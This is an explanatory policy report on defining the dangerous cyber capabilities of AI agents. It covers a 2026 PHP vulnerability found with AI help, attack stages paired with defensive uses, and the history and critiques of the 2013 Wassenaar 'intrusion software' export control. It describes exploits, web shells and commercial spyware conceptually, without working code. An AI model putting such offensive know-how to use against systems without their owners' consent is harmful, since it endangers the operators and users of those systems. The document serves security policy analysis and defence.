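# Defining dangerous cyber capabilities of AI agents without blocking defensive use

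## What attackers and defenders both need from AI agents

In AI policy, a dangerous cyber capability is an ability to attack computers, or to help someone attack them, that a law or a company's own rules single out for extra safeguards. The subject now centres on AI agents, which are AI models joined to software that lets them use tools and take many steps towards a goal with little human help. Agents can find flaws in widely used programs and write working attacks on them. Defenders want the same help because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. Such abilities have both harmful and legitimate uses (they are "dual-use"), so it is hard to define which ones are dangerous. Governments faced an earlier version of this problem in 2013, when a group of states agreed to control exports of "intrusion software" in terms that also covered security researchers' everyday tools. The problem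 returned in June 2026 with a US export order on two models from the AI company Anthropic.

Anyone judging such a rule needs to know what the work looks like. A case from October 2026 introduces most of the vocabulary.

### One pair of flaws, from discovery to patch

PHP is a free programming language, maintained by volunteers, that builds web pages on a server before sending them to a visitor's browser. It runs roughly 75 per cent of the websites whose language can be identified. According to AsiaOne's *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), the security firm Calif found a vulnerability in PHP on 1 August 2026 with the help of an AI model. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make it do something its owner does not want. There turned out to be two vulnerabilities, and either could let someone without a password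 run commands on a web server. The security researcher AndrewMohawk (2026), in *Picking apart PHP2Shell*, traced both to mistakes in how PHP handles memory. In one, PHP leaves an internal list half built and later cleans it up as though it were complete. In the other, a long-running PHP process keeps a memory address after the request that owned the memory has ended. In both cases, PHP treats bytes crafted by an attacker as its own data.

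Until a fix came out, these were zero-days, vulnerabilities that the software's maker has not yet fixed, usually because it does not know of them. But a small team of PHP's maintainers had known of this bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). Calif's *php2shell* traces the line of attack back to 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser found a related flaw and judged it too critical to publish his attack code. Two commercial firms later wrote their own versions and kept them private.

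That attack code is an exploit, meaning code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit can take a lot of work. AndrewMohawk could trigger each PHP flaw, but running a command also required memory addresses that depend on the particular copy of PHP, the processor and the server's set-up. An intermediate step is the proof of concept, an exploit that does just enough to show that the flaw is real, often on a machine set up to make it easy. Defenders also write proofs of concept, to convince a maintainer, judge how bad a flaw is and check that a fix works. AndrewMohawk, for example, was looking for a stopgap to use before the fixes arrived. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers with AI help went from the two-year-old bug to working exploits in two weeks.

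Calif was auditing PHP's source code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI paid for the work through Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source software. Constantin (2026) adds in *PHP2Shell* that a team at Wiz, a security company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, found the flaws independently some weeks later. Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own autonomous research tool, Atlas, which is an agent in the sense given above. A model alone takes in and produces text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. For example, the model outputs a request for a source file and the harness fetches it. The model then generates an input that might crash the program, the harness runs the program with that input and returns the result, and the cycle repeats.

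Wiz and Calif disagree about how much AI contributed to their findings. Wiz wrote that the manual work would have been hard to do, and harder to scale, before AI. Calif said that it used only generally available models with no special tooling, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

A discovery like this normally leads to coordinated disclosure, in which the finders tell the maintainers privately and everyone keeps the flaw secret until a patch, a corrected version of the software, is ready. OpenAI lists the steps in between as confirming the flaw, understanding its impact, writing and testing the patch, coordinating the announcement and helping people install it. For PHP this took 81 days, and the flaws did not stay entirely secret. On 17 October Amazon's security team saw someone try them on a honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract attackers. Amazon could not say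 how that person had learned of them. Details then leaked before the planned disclosure, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*.

The cyber agencies of the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline. McElroy (2026) reports in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that the Dutch cybersecurity agency took down its own site, Wikipedia's operator and the Internet Archive took systems offline, and Britain ordered dozens of official websites offline. On 21 October, PHP released patches for the two flaws, rating each 9.2 out of 10 for severity. But of the 2.6 million machines counted by the internet-scanning firm Censys, about 1.5 million reported a version of PHP for which no fix existed.

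A server's owner can pay for a penetration test, an attack carried out with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The tester may send the server exactly what a criminal would send. Only the permission differs, and an AI model can't directly verify it from the request.

### What exploitation followed

A patch also helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was, and AI tools make the comparison easy. One security researcher told reporters to expect the "mass compromise of every vulnerable web server on the internet". *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity did begin shortly after the patches. By the morning of 26 October, one laboratory's decoys and sensors had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed,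 but mass attacks remain elusive*.

Successes were much rarer. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 on decoy servers that Karimi had set up to favour the attacker. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, withdrew its statement that an attack on a European government agency had exploited the PHP flaws. The head of the security firm Trail of Bits said the firm had an exploit that worked on ordinary production servers, but the firm did not release it.

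Three days later, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations. Greig also reported a more serious claim by Dream, another security company, that a Chinese group had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, and reached servers affiliated with the US government. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on Dream's report, so the details rest on one company's evidence. An outside expert did think they fitted a group already known for attacking such devices.

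In late November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another PHP flaw that reopened the route. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. The shutdowns and the rush to patch may have prevented something worse. But more than half of the machines in the Censys count had no fix to install, and by late October nobody had reported mass exploitation of those either. This suggests that much of the protection came from the difficulty of writing a dependable exploit. If so, an AI agent that can write dependable exploits matters more than one that only finds another flaw.

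### Where attack and defence use the same skill

Attacks tend to go through similar stages, though attackers skip some and repeat others. Dream's account of the firewall campaign gives details of most of these stages.

| Stage | What the attacker did, according to Dream | Defensive job that uses the same skill |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Listed about 19,000 firewalls with an internet search engine, then narrowed them by country and version to 240 targets | Listing an organisation's own exposed machines and watching for threats to them |
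| Finding a flaw and preparing the attack | Built a version of the PHP exploit for one make of firewall | Auditing code; working out which products a known flaw affects |
| Exploitation | Broke into 24 firewalls, using a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control | Penetration testing; proving that a flaw is serious; testing a patch |
| Keeping access and staying hidden | Planted web shells for later use | Little beyond recognising and removing them |
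| Spreading through the network | Collected passwords and user lists, and concentrated on three servers | Tracing how far an intruder could get, so as to close the path |
| Taking data or doing damage | Obtained private keys and a map of the network; one firewall crashed and never came back | Little beyond spotting the theft and rehearsing recovery |

Sorting by capability instead of by stage shows the same overlap between what attackers and defenders need. Gathering intelligence on a target corresponds to monitoring one's own systems, writing malware to writing security tools, and running hacking tools to running protective ones. Breaking in, whether through a technical flaw or by deceiving a person, corresponds to building software and networks that are hard to break into, and staying hidden corresponds to detecting intruders.

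Some of these pairs overlap much more than others. An agent that looks for a way into a program does the same work whether the result is used to patch the program or to break into it. Hiding and detecting overlap less. Each side studies the other, but a defender who must understand how intruders hide seldom needs an agent that hides. For example, MITRE's *Server Software Component* (2019), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes a web shell as a script placed on a web server to serve as a gateway into the network, and lists it under persistence, meaning ways to keep access. Defenders need to find these scripts, but hardly any need to plant one on a live server, and even fewer need to wipe a stranger's disks or steal a stranger's files.

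Some organisations hire testers to imitate a whole attack campaign, including how attackers hide, to learn whether their own staff would notice. So even the late stages of an attack have some legitimate users, though far fewer than code auditing has.

A rule that applied only to the late stages would hinder defenders least, but attackers also need AI least in those stages. Web shells were common enough to have an entry in MITRE's catalogue in 2019, and anyone who has already broken in can use old tools for the rest. In the PHP case, AI made the early work easier, and defenders were doing that same work.

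### What the strongest agents could do by late 2026

The strongest agents can find serious, previously unknown flaws in some of the most heavily examined software in the world, write exploits for many of them and draft patches. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Daybreak* reported that its models had found critical vulnerabilities in major browsers, network infrastructure and operating systems, and had generated patches for them. Anti-Abuse's list of the programme's results includes 24 exploits that give an ordinary Linux user greater control over the machine, 34 vulnerabilities in the FreeBSD operating system and ten exploitable ones in Apple's Safari browser. According to SecurityWeek, GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that OpenAI reserves for verified defenders, can analyse a large body of code, judge whether an attacker could reach a flaw, and write and test a patch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak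 with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reported that OpenAI now calls patching the bottleneck because finding flaws has become so quick. Calif made its PHP find about six weeks after the June announcement using only generally available models, although the firm cautioned that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts. Evidence on the later stages of an attack is thinner. Dream found signs that the firewall attacker had installed Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but it is unclear how much of the intrusion the models carried out.

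### Catching defenders and missing attackers

A definition of dangerous capability can fail by covering defenders or by leaving out attackers, and the PHP case shows how easily one definition can do both. A rule restricting any agent able to discover zero-days in widely used software would have covered the Calif and Wiz audits, which produced the fix. It would have done little about the firewall campaign, which took place mostly in the three days after the PHP patches came out and relied on a flaw that others had already found. A rule restricting agents able to write a working exploit for any flaw, old or new, would have covered the firewall attacker, but also Trail of Bits and anyone else who writes an exploit to test a patch. If Calif and Dream are right about which tools people used, a rule restricting only the most powerful restricted models would have affected neither attackers nor defenders.

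The two errors also differ in how easily people notice them. A rule that misses an attacker eventually leads to a breach, with a date and a victim. If the rule instead stops an audit, the flaw stays in place, as PHP's had for more than a decade, and nobody notices the missing patch. A drafter who learns only from incidents will therefore keep widening the definition. Waiting for better evidence also carries risk. In an international review of AI risks, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They also report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

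## The 2013 definition of intrusion software and why it caught too much

In December 2013, the 41 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their shared lists of arms and dual-use items, whose export each state controls through its own laws. The aim was to stop companies selling spyware to repressive governments. The drafters knew that security researchers used many of the same techniques and tried to exclude that work, but many researchers concluded that the text covered them anyway.

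### Why Britain and France proposed the control

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, the archives of fallen governments showed who had sold them surveillance equipment. *Amesys*, an article by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes how Wall Street Journal reporters found intercepted messages in an abandoned internet monitoring centre in Tripoli that August. They also found a training manual for Eagle, a surveillance system made by the French company Amesys. The newspaper put the market for surveillance tools at about $5 billion a year, up from "nearly zero" in 2001. *Uncontrolled Global Surveillance* (Maurer, Omanovic and Wagner, 2014) used this figure to argue for new export controls.

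Existing law barely covered this trade. According to EDRi, the French government said it had not known of Amesys's export because the technology counted as neither arms nor dual-use goods. Britain did control FinFisher, a range of spyware from the British-German company Gamma, but reportedly only because it used encryption, which the control lists already covered. This explanation comes from Anderson's *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, a defence of the new controls written for the digital rights group Access.

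In February 2013, the French prime minister asked for strict control of such exports, according to papers of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. In Britain, parliamentary committees pressed the government to act. Both countries had faced particular criticism for allowing the sales, and each submitted a proposal, according to Tim Maurer's testimony to a US commission, which the Carnegie Endowment published as *Internet Freedom and Export Controls* (2016).

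France's proposal covered systems that search a whole country's internet traffic, as Eagle did, while Britain's covered spyware on one person's phone or computer. The best-known examples of such spyware were FinSpy, part of the FinFisher range, and Remote Control System, from the Italian company Hacking Team. The makers of both said they sold only to governments. Both programs copied data from the device and let an operator send it commands, and FinFisher was advertised as able to bypass 40 antivirus systems. A companion product, FinFly ISP, sat inside an internet provider's network and inserted FinSpy into files as customers downloaded them. Anderson describes an installation in Turkmenistan that covered every internet user in the country.

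The campaign group Privacy International had spent two years pressing for controls. Sanctions already banned many surveillance exports to Syria and Iran, but the group's *The UK & surveillance exports* called sanctions too ad hoc and political to be a permanent solution. According to Anderson, licensing should work because this kind of spyware needs installation, support and constant updates, so the seller stays in touch with the customer and can notice if the system moves or changes hands.

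Governments also had security reasons for the controls. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists theft of sensitive data and attacks on critical infrastructure among the concerns behind them, along with human rights abuses. Britain's working title was "Advanced Persistent Threat Software and related equipment (offensive cyber tools)". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled intruder who stays inside a network for a long time, so the title covered much more than spyware used to watch dissidents.

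### The definition, clause by clause

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) contains the 2013 wording. Software counted as intrusion software only if it met two criteria, one for its design and one for its effect.

Software passed the design test if its makers had "specially designed or modified" it for either of two purposes: to stay hidden from "monitoring tools", or to "defeat" what the list calls "protective countermeasures". Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques that ensure code runs safely, and the list gives three examples. Data execution prevention stops a processor from running data as code. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) loads parts of a program at unpredictable memory addresses. Sandboxing limits what a program can reach on the machine.

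The effect test had two alternative clauses:

- Clause (a) applied to software that extracts data from a device, or modifies system or user data.
- Clause (b) applied to software that modifies "the standard execution path of a program or process" to make it run "externally provided instructions".

An execution path is the sequence of instructions that a program follows as it runs. The PHP exploits of October 2026 would meet clause (b) because they make a web server run an attacker's commands. An exploit that also worked out where ASLR had placed code and data in memory would meet the design test too.

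The definition explicitly excluded debuggers, which let a programmer pause and inspect a running program; hypervisors, which run several virtual computers on one machine; and reverse-engineering tools, which help reconstruct how a program works. It also excluded copy-protection software and software for tracking or recovering devices.

France's control on network surveillance, by contrast, applied only to systems that did everything on a long list, including mapping a person's relationships. Anderson found that this left out the ordinary traffic-inspection equipment behind several scandals. Privacy International had campaigned for the controls, and its *International Agreement Reached Controlling Export Of Mass And Intrusive Surveillance Technology*, published within days of the agreement, cautiously welcomed both. But it called the French one too narrow and the definition of intrusion software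 "overly broad", before most critics had noticed the problem.

### Controlling the tools around the spyware

States required licences for certain items related to intrusion software, mainly through three entries, but not for intrusion software itself. Anderson matched the entries to the two companies' brochures and manuals.

| Entry | What needs a licence | Examples, from Anderson |
|---|---|---|
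| 4.A.5 | Systems, equipment and components specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | FinFly ISP; FinUSB, a USB device that infects a computer |
| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for the same purposes | FinSpy Agent, the operator's console; FinSpy Master, the server that collects data from infected devices |
| 4.E.1.c | "Technology" for developing intrusion software | Advice to a government on fitting a spyware system into its network |

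In export law, "technology" means know-how, such as technical drawings or technical help. Other entries covered software for building the controlled systems. FinSpy, the program installed on the victim's phone, needed no licence under this scheme.

The drafters chose this arrangement because security researchers and antivirus companies constantly send each other malware samples, and a control on malware would have hindered this exchange. Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* gives this reason after a discussion with people who had drafted and negotiated the text. Negotiators also told contributors to Just Security, a legal analysis site, that they meant to control products like FinFisher, but not exploits or rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence).

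Exemptions that applied to the whole list gave some further protection. Nobody needed a licence for published software or know-how, or for basic scientific research. Software was also exempt if the seller offered it to the public without restriction and the buyer could install it without much help.

Entry 4.E.1.c did not fit this plan well. Read literally, it let a researcher send an exploit abroad without a licence but required one for an unpublished explanation of how to write an exploit. The explanation may be more useful than the exploit to someone trying to fix the flaw.

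### Detours, BlackICE and automatic exploit generation

*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software ... Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, October 2014) applied the 2013 definition to software that defenders used.

Bratus and colleagues gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library (a package of code that programmers build into their own programs). Detours rewrites Windows functions in memory so that calls to them go to the programmer's code instead, which matches clause (b) almost word for word. Developers use it to monitor, debug and patch software, and malware authors use it too. Detours also includes components that manage and automate the changes, which they place under "operation" in 4.D.4.

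The design test is harder to meet, since Detours is not designed to evade antivirus programs. But Bratus and colleagues argue that "defeat" has no clear limit. Software that patches a running program typically has to search memory for the addresses that ASLR has randomized, and a judge could call that defeating ASLR. This reading seems strained for Detours, but a programmer would need legal advice to be sure.

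BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, also fits clause (b), because it installed itself by changing the operating system's execution path. Robert Graham built it without waiting for Microsoft to offer one. Even if BlackICE were intrusion software, the firewall itself would need no licence. The difficulty would be with the tools for making and installing it. Graham could insert the protective code by hand, but Bratus and colleagues say that hardening an iPhone in the same way would take automation, and automated tools fall under "generation" and "delivery". Anderson lists BlackICE as outside the definition. The answer depends on whether getting past the phone maker's restrictions for the owner's benefit counts as defeating a sandbox, which the text leaves unclear.

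Automatic exploit generation needs no strained reading at all. The method comes from software verification, in which a tool checks whether a program always satisfies some safety property. Here the tool looks for a path through the program along which an attacker could take control, and then produces an input that drives the program down it. Defenders want this because large programs contain more bugs than anyone can fix promptly, and the exploits show which to fix first. If the exploit gets past ASLR and runs outside instructions, it is intrusion software under clause (b). The tool that made it is then software specially designed for the "generation" of intrusion software, which is what 4.D.4 controls. (A general-purpose AI agent is a less clear case, because nobody designed it specially for exploits.)

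A published academic prototype would be covered by the general exemptions. But Bratus and colleagues point out that such tools usually pass from university groups to start-ups, which have the engineers to make them work on real software. A start-up that keeps its code private and helps each customer set it up could lose both the exemption for published software and the one for software on general sale.

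Fuzzers feed a program malformed inputs and watch for crashes. Anderson grouped them with the exempt debuggers, while Bratus and colleagues thought they were controlled. A fuzzer that only reports crashes does not come close to generating intrusion software. But early fuzzers that did only this produced more leads than developers could investigate, so newer ones also test whether a crash is exploitable. This helps defenders decide what to fix, but it also brings fuzzers closer to the software that 4.D.4 controls.

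Attack tools have also changed defenders' minds. Return-oriented programming assembles an attack from snippets of code already present in the target. Researchers with experience of attacking systems expected that software could find those snippets automatically, but vendors saw the threat less clearly. According to Bratus and colleagues, defenders had no proper way to test their protections until there were working compilers for such attacks. The control would cover those compilers too.

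### Where the two tiers and the exemptions failed

The two-tier plan depended on being able to tell a program from the tool that makes or runs it. Programmers routinely move code from a program into a library, and then into a tool that writes the code automatically. Bratus and colleagues asked which of these moves turns an uncontrolled program into a controlled tool. Just Security's contributors asked whether the controlled item would be the single line "install rootkit.exe".

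The named exclusions had a similar weakness because they applied to finished products. A debugger, for example, contains a module that diverts the execution of the program being inspected. If someone released an improved version of that module alone, the exclusion for debuggers might not cover it.

The definition also left out some exploits. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, note that many exploits run no outside instructions, and that these have probably become more common as memory protections have improved. Clause (a) would still cover those that steal or alter data, if they were also designed to evade detection or defeat protections.

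The exemption for software on general sale probably did more to undermine the control's purpose. State-linked attackers had used two cheap spyware products, BlackShades and DarkComet, to target dissidents and others abroad. BlackShades cost $40 for unlimited use, whereas FinFisher cost at least €1,170 per target. Because anyone could buy BlackShades, the control did not apply to it. But a company that sold a penetration-testing tool only to vetted professionals, to limit misuse, would no longer be selling "without restriction" and could lose the exemption, which gave sellers a reason not to vet their customers.

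### Whose intentions make a path "standard"

Export lists usually describe items by what they can do, so that officials don't have to guess how anyone intends to use them. For example, the same Wassenaar list controls computers above 8.0 "weighted teraflops", a measure of speed that an engineer can calculate. Bratus (2015) argues in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that clause (b) is not a technical test of this kind, although it looks like one.

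The argument depends on what makes an execution path "standard". The code alone cannot determine this, because some advanced attacks manipulate a system that is running exactly as its designers built it. How often a path runs cannot determine it either, because programs have to handle rare conditions correctly, and many keep old features that almost nobody uses. Attackers have exploited such features, and the developers said only afterwards, in some cases more than 20 years later, that they had never meant them to work that way.

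The remaining option is the specification, which describes what the programmers intended. Computer science has no general method for inferring intentions from code, and programmers are often wrong about what their own programs do. Bratus says such a method would make vulnerabilities easy to find and attacks easy to stop, so nobody would need the control. Clause (b) therefore in effect defines intrusion software as software that makes a program do something its programmers did not intend, and most of the fixes that defenders apply also do this.

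Bratus finds the same assumption in the phrase "protective countermeasures", which implies that these measures help the defender. But ransomware, which locks a victim's data and demands payment, uses them to protect itself and hinder recovery, so the people trying to restore the machine have to defeat them.

Clause (b) can still be applied when the intention is obvious. For example, PHP's maintainers clearly did not mean web servers to run strangers' commands. The more serious problem is that the clause relies on the wrong person's intentions. An intrusion is wrongful because the computer's owner has not agreed to it, but clause (b) depends on what the maker of the target program intended. It therefore treats a firewall that Microsoft had not planned for the same way as spyware.

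### Dullien on legal doubt and government pressure

The security researcher Thomas Dullien was more worried about the power that vague wording gave to governments. In *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015), Dullien explains that researchers who want to prove that a flaw is real have to build an exploit reliable enough to be dangerous. Dullien lived in Switzerland, shared code with colleagues in other countries and sometimes carried working exploits across borders. If these activities counted as exporting, Dullien's routine work could be illegal.

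Dullien imagines a country called Elbonia, where a researcher named Bob reports browser flaws to an American company. Elbonia's intelligence service wants exploits to use against violent separatists. Its officers invite Bob for coffee, mention that he has been breaking export law, and say future licences will be easy to get if the service can use each exploit for three months first. This pressure could work without anyone prosecuting Bob. Dullien expected researchers either to hand their discoveries to their own governments or to take jobs with defence contractors, which already know how to deal with export rules. Governments had already used licences as leverage in encryption, to get weakened products or access to keys.

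The story assumes that Bob's exploits need a licence, which the two tiers were supposed to rule out, and Dullien quotes the definition without the entries that list what states control. But the officers could still cite 4.E.1.c, since a good private report explains how the exploit works and is not yet published. Dullien also worried about people who study government spyware and send captured copies to colleagues abroad. The tiers protect them if they send only the implant taken from a victim's phone, but 4.D.4 would cover a captured attack kit that included the operator's console. Dullien was predicting pressure on researchers and gives no real case of a government using the 2013 text in this way.

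### Controlling the removal of data instead

Bratus and colleagues proposed replacing "intrusion software" with "exfiltration software", meaning software that secretly sends data out of a device or network. They reasoned that surveillance has not happened until the watcher receives something. Spyware could store its recordings on the victim's device, but someone would then have to collect them in person, and the victim might notice the growing files.

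Bratus and colleagues' definition covers software designed to transmit data that it did not create, unless the data's creator, or a user or administrator of the machine, has given informed permission. This permission must be explicit and given through an interface that makes clear what will be sent and to whom. The definition also makes an exception where the system provides the data "as part of routine and expected behavior". It separately covers software designed to send data out of a network when no user or administrator there directed its installation or operation. Bratus and colleagues checked the wording against shopping cookies, targeted advertising and phone apps, and judged that it covered none of them.

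This handles defensive tools much better than the 2013 text does, because Detours, BlackICE and an exploit generator are not designed to send anyone's files anywhere. FinSpy, which needed no licence under the 2013 scheme, would come under direct control.

A definition that requires software to send data out would miss destructive software that doesn't, such as a program that wipes disks or shuts down a power station, or ransomware that encrypts files without copying them. Clause (a) of the 2013 definition covered such programs if they were designed to evade detection, because it included modifying system or user data. The narrower definition would also miss an exploit that only gives an attacker control of a machine, even if the attacker then copied files with ordinary commands. It would probably miss FinFly ISP as well, since that product was used to put spyware onto devices. Most of these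 gaps are tolerable to someone concerned only with the surveillance of dissidents. They are much harder to accept for a government that also wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure, as the states behind the 2013 control did.

The alternative also relies on intentions. "Routine and expected behavior" leaves open whose expectations count, the same question Bratus raised a year later about the "standard" path. Permission also depends on the particular use, as in a penetration test, but a licensing officer has to judge a program before anyone has installed it. Still, the definition depends on whether the people whose data and machines are at stake agreed, which is much closer to what makes spying wrong than a software company's plans are.

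### What the supporters replied

Privacy International answered many of the critics' examples by pointing to the words "specially designed". It argued that a tool would not need a licence merely because it could help someone create or deliver intrusion software. On this reading, the control did not cover zero-day exploits, vulnerability reports, the vulnerability scanner Nessus, or jailbreaks, which phone owners use to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. The group also thought Britain was unlikely to have overlooked the effect on its cybersecurity industry, because the country was spending £860 million over five years on promoting that industry. But the group admitted that most countries had not defined "specially designed", and that commercial penetration-testing products remained a serious worry.

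Anderson went further, arguing that exploits are at most one ingredient of some spyware, and that vulnerability research is a separate activity even when people sell the results. Anderson found it easy to tell FinFisher's and Hacking Team's products from testing tools, because the products had no conceivable use in strengthening security. Anderson was less sure about tools for delivering intrusion software, since FinFisher had built its FinTrack product on BackTrack, an open-source toolkit for security audits. Anderson also accepted that a proof of concept can resemble intrusion software, but urged governments not to read the text as covering proofs of concept. Anderson said officials should judge doubtful products by their advertising, their customers and how closely they were tied to a particular spyware system.

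Anderson's advice is sensible for recognising products like FinFisher, which was openly marketed for what it was, but the evidence he recommends lies outside the definition. An official can ask an exporter for brochures and customer lists, but a researcher reading the control list can't be sure that the official will ask or will find the answers persuasive. States could also read the text more broadly, as the United States did in its 2015 proposal, which expressly included penetration-testing products. Later amendments exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

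According to testimony from the security company Symantec, which Maurer quoted to the US commission, Italy meanwhile gave the spyware maker Hacking Team a blanket licence to export around the world, including to many of the countries that the control was meant to stop from getting spyware.

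## How the intrusion software controls were rewritten, 2015 to 2022

EU members began applying the 2013 controls at the start of 2015. The United States did not apply them until March 2022, after one failed attempt and a renegotiation that changed the text for every Wassenaar state.

### The American proposal of May 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs dual-use export controls, usually puts new Wassenaar entries straight into its regulations. While drafting the intrusion software entries, officials began to worry that the one on "technology" for developing such software would hamper American cyber defence, including the government's own. They therefore published the entries as a proposal in May 2015 and asked for comments. In *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf* (2016), Wolf, who ran export administration at the department, told Congress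 that this step was unprecedented and that the control was meant for products like those of Hacking Team, FinFisher and Vupen. Vupen, a French company, is an odd example because it was best known for selling exploits, which negotiators had said they did not mean to control.

Despite the officials' worries, the proposal was stricter than the Wassenaar text. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* proposed requiring a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. Almost the only exception was for exports to or on behalf of the US government. BIS promised to look favourably on sales to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies, to commercial partners in certain friendly countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But it set a policy of "presumptive denial", meaning refusal by default, for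 anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". Officials could also ask applicants for the source code of the controlled functions.

The requirement also applied inside the United States. American law treats giving controlled software or know-how to a foreign national as a "deemed export" to that person's country, even if both people work in the same office.

The Wassenaar entries do not mention penetration testing, but BIS wrote that they covered testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses. It also read controlled "technology" as including "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". On its own initiative, BIS added the presumption of denial and removed an exception for mass-market software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2015), a digital rights group, pointed out that Britain's version did not restrict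 fuzzing, jailbreaking or vulnerability reports. EFF also complained that the proposal dropped Wassenaar's general exemptions, which was only partly right because BIS said that published software and know-how would stay outside the controls.

### Who objected, and to what

BIS received almost 300 comments, virtually all of them negative according to Wolf. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main complaints:

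- The entries were too broad and, as a technical matter, failed to describe what governments wanted to control.
- Licensing would place a heavy burden on legitimate transactions that improve security.
- The control on know-how could cripple legitimate research.

Security vendors objected on commercial and technical grounds. McGuire (2016), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Symantec filed fewer than a dozen export licence applications a year and would need about 1,000 new licences to begin with. McGuire also expected start-ups without compliance staff to fare worse, and said some of the industry might move abroad. The technical objection was that BIS had not defined "rootkit". Like rootkits, Symantec's antivirus products hook into the operating system, which lets them intercept and inspect data. Licence applications for ordinary antivirus software might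 therefore have faced presumptive denial.

Large software firms worried most about delay. *Written Testimony of Cristin Flynn Goodwin* (Goodwin, 2016) describes a situation that arose at Microsoft more than 1,000 times a year, in which a researcher in, say, Switzerland reports a possible flaw and sends a proof of concept, along with the tool that reproduced it. Under the controls, Microsoft's American employee would probably need a licence before discussing the details. The application would take six to ten hours to prepare, and getting the licence would take about 30 days. Sharing a test or a possible fix with developers of other nationalities could require more licences. Google (2015) expected to need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands, because the controls could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even in-person conversations. The delays would have burdened the companies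 and left their customers exposed while they waited.

Mulholland (2016), in *Testimony for the Record*, described a real case at VMware, whose software runs data centres. A researcher in Poland, working for a Dutch company, found a critical flaw. VMware's response managers were in the United States and Canada, and the team that wrote the patch was in India. Mulholland said such rules would have required several licences across the five countries, and thought the flaw would probably have gone unreported. But the EU's version of the controls was apparently already in force when the researcher reported the flaw. Either European officials read the text more narrowly than VMware did, or the researcher didn't know or care about the controls.

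Bratus (2015) wrote to BIS about research at Dartmouth College on "smart grid" devices, which help to run electricity networks. The Dartmouth laboratory had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access to the devices, so the exemption for published work would not have applied. Many of the graduate students were foreign nationals, so discussing the findings with them could have been a deemed export.

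Bratus also objected on technical grounds that the phrase "communication with" intrusion software would cover malware sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where analysts run captured malware and watch what it does, and could cover tools for rescuing computers from ransomware. BIS had tried to reassure researchers by saying that they could share the causes of a vulnerability without a licence. Bratus replied that a detailed account of an unknown flaw's cause is what enables someone to exploit it, much as knowing the quadratic formula enables someone to solve quadratic equations. BIS seemed to be exempting this information from licensing in its guidance while applying a presumption in the proposal that licences for it would be denied.

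EFF found the same confusion on a BIS conference call. An official said that vulnerability research was generally free of controls, but software used to develop zero-day exploits for sale was not. Researchers use the same software for academic proofs of concept, and EFF wrote that the only difference between the two uses was "the existence of a price tag". EFF feared a ban on sharing vulnerability research without a licence, and thought such a ban might also violate the constitutional right to free speech.

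In Congress, 125 members signed a letter of protest to the president's national security adviser. *Wassenaar* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017), the record of a joint hearing in January 2016, shows what worried them. John Ratcliffe, a subcommittee chairman, asked whether the control would undermine a law passed the month before to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats. Cedric Richmond, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, relayed experts' doubts about whether the control would work, since repressive governments might turn to criminal suppliers.

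Nearly all of these harms were predictions, and many of the predictions came from companies that would have had to pay for compliance, so the estimates of licence numbers deserve some suspicion. The technical objections are harder to dismiss, because anyone can compare how a malware sandbox works with the entry's wording.

### Failure in 2016, agreement in 2017

By January 2016, Wolf could promise only that BIS would not implement the proposed rule. Months of meetings with industry had failed to produce better wording. McGuire said this was because attackers' and testers' tools differ only in the user's intent, and the State Department, which led the American delegation to Wassenaar, had refused to discuss intent. Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) quotes the State Department's Ann Ganzer, who admitted at the hearing that, with the information now available,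 "clearly we would have negotiated differently".

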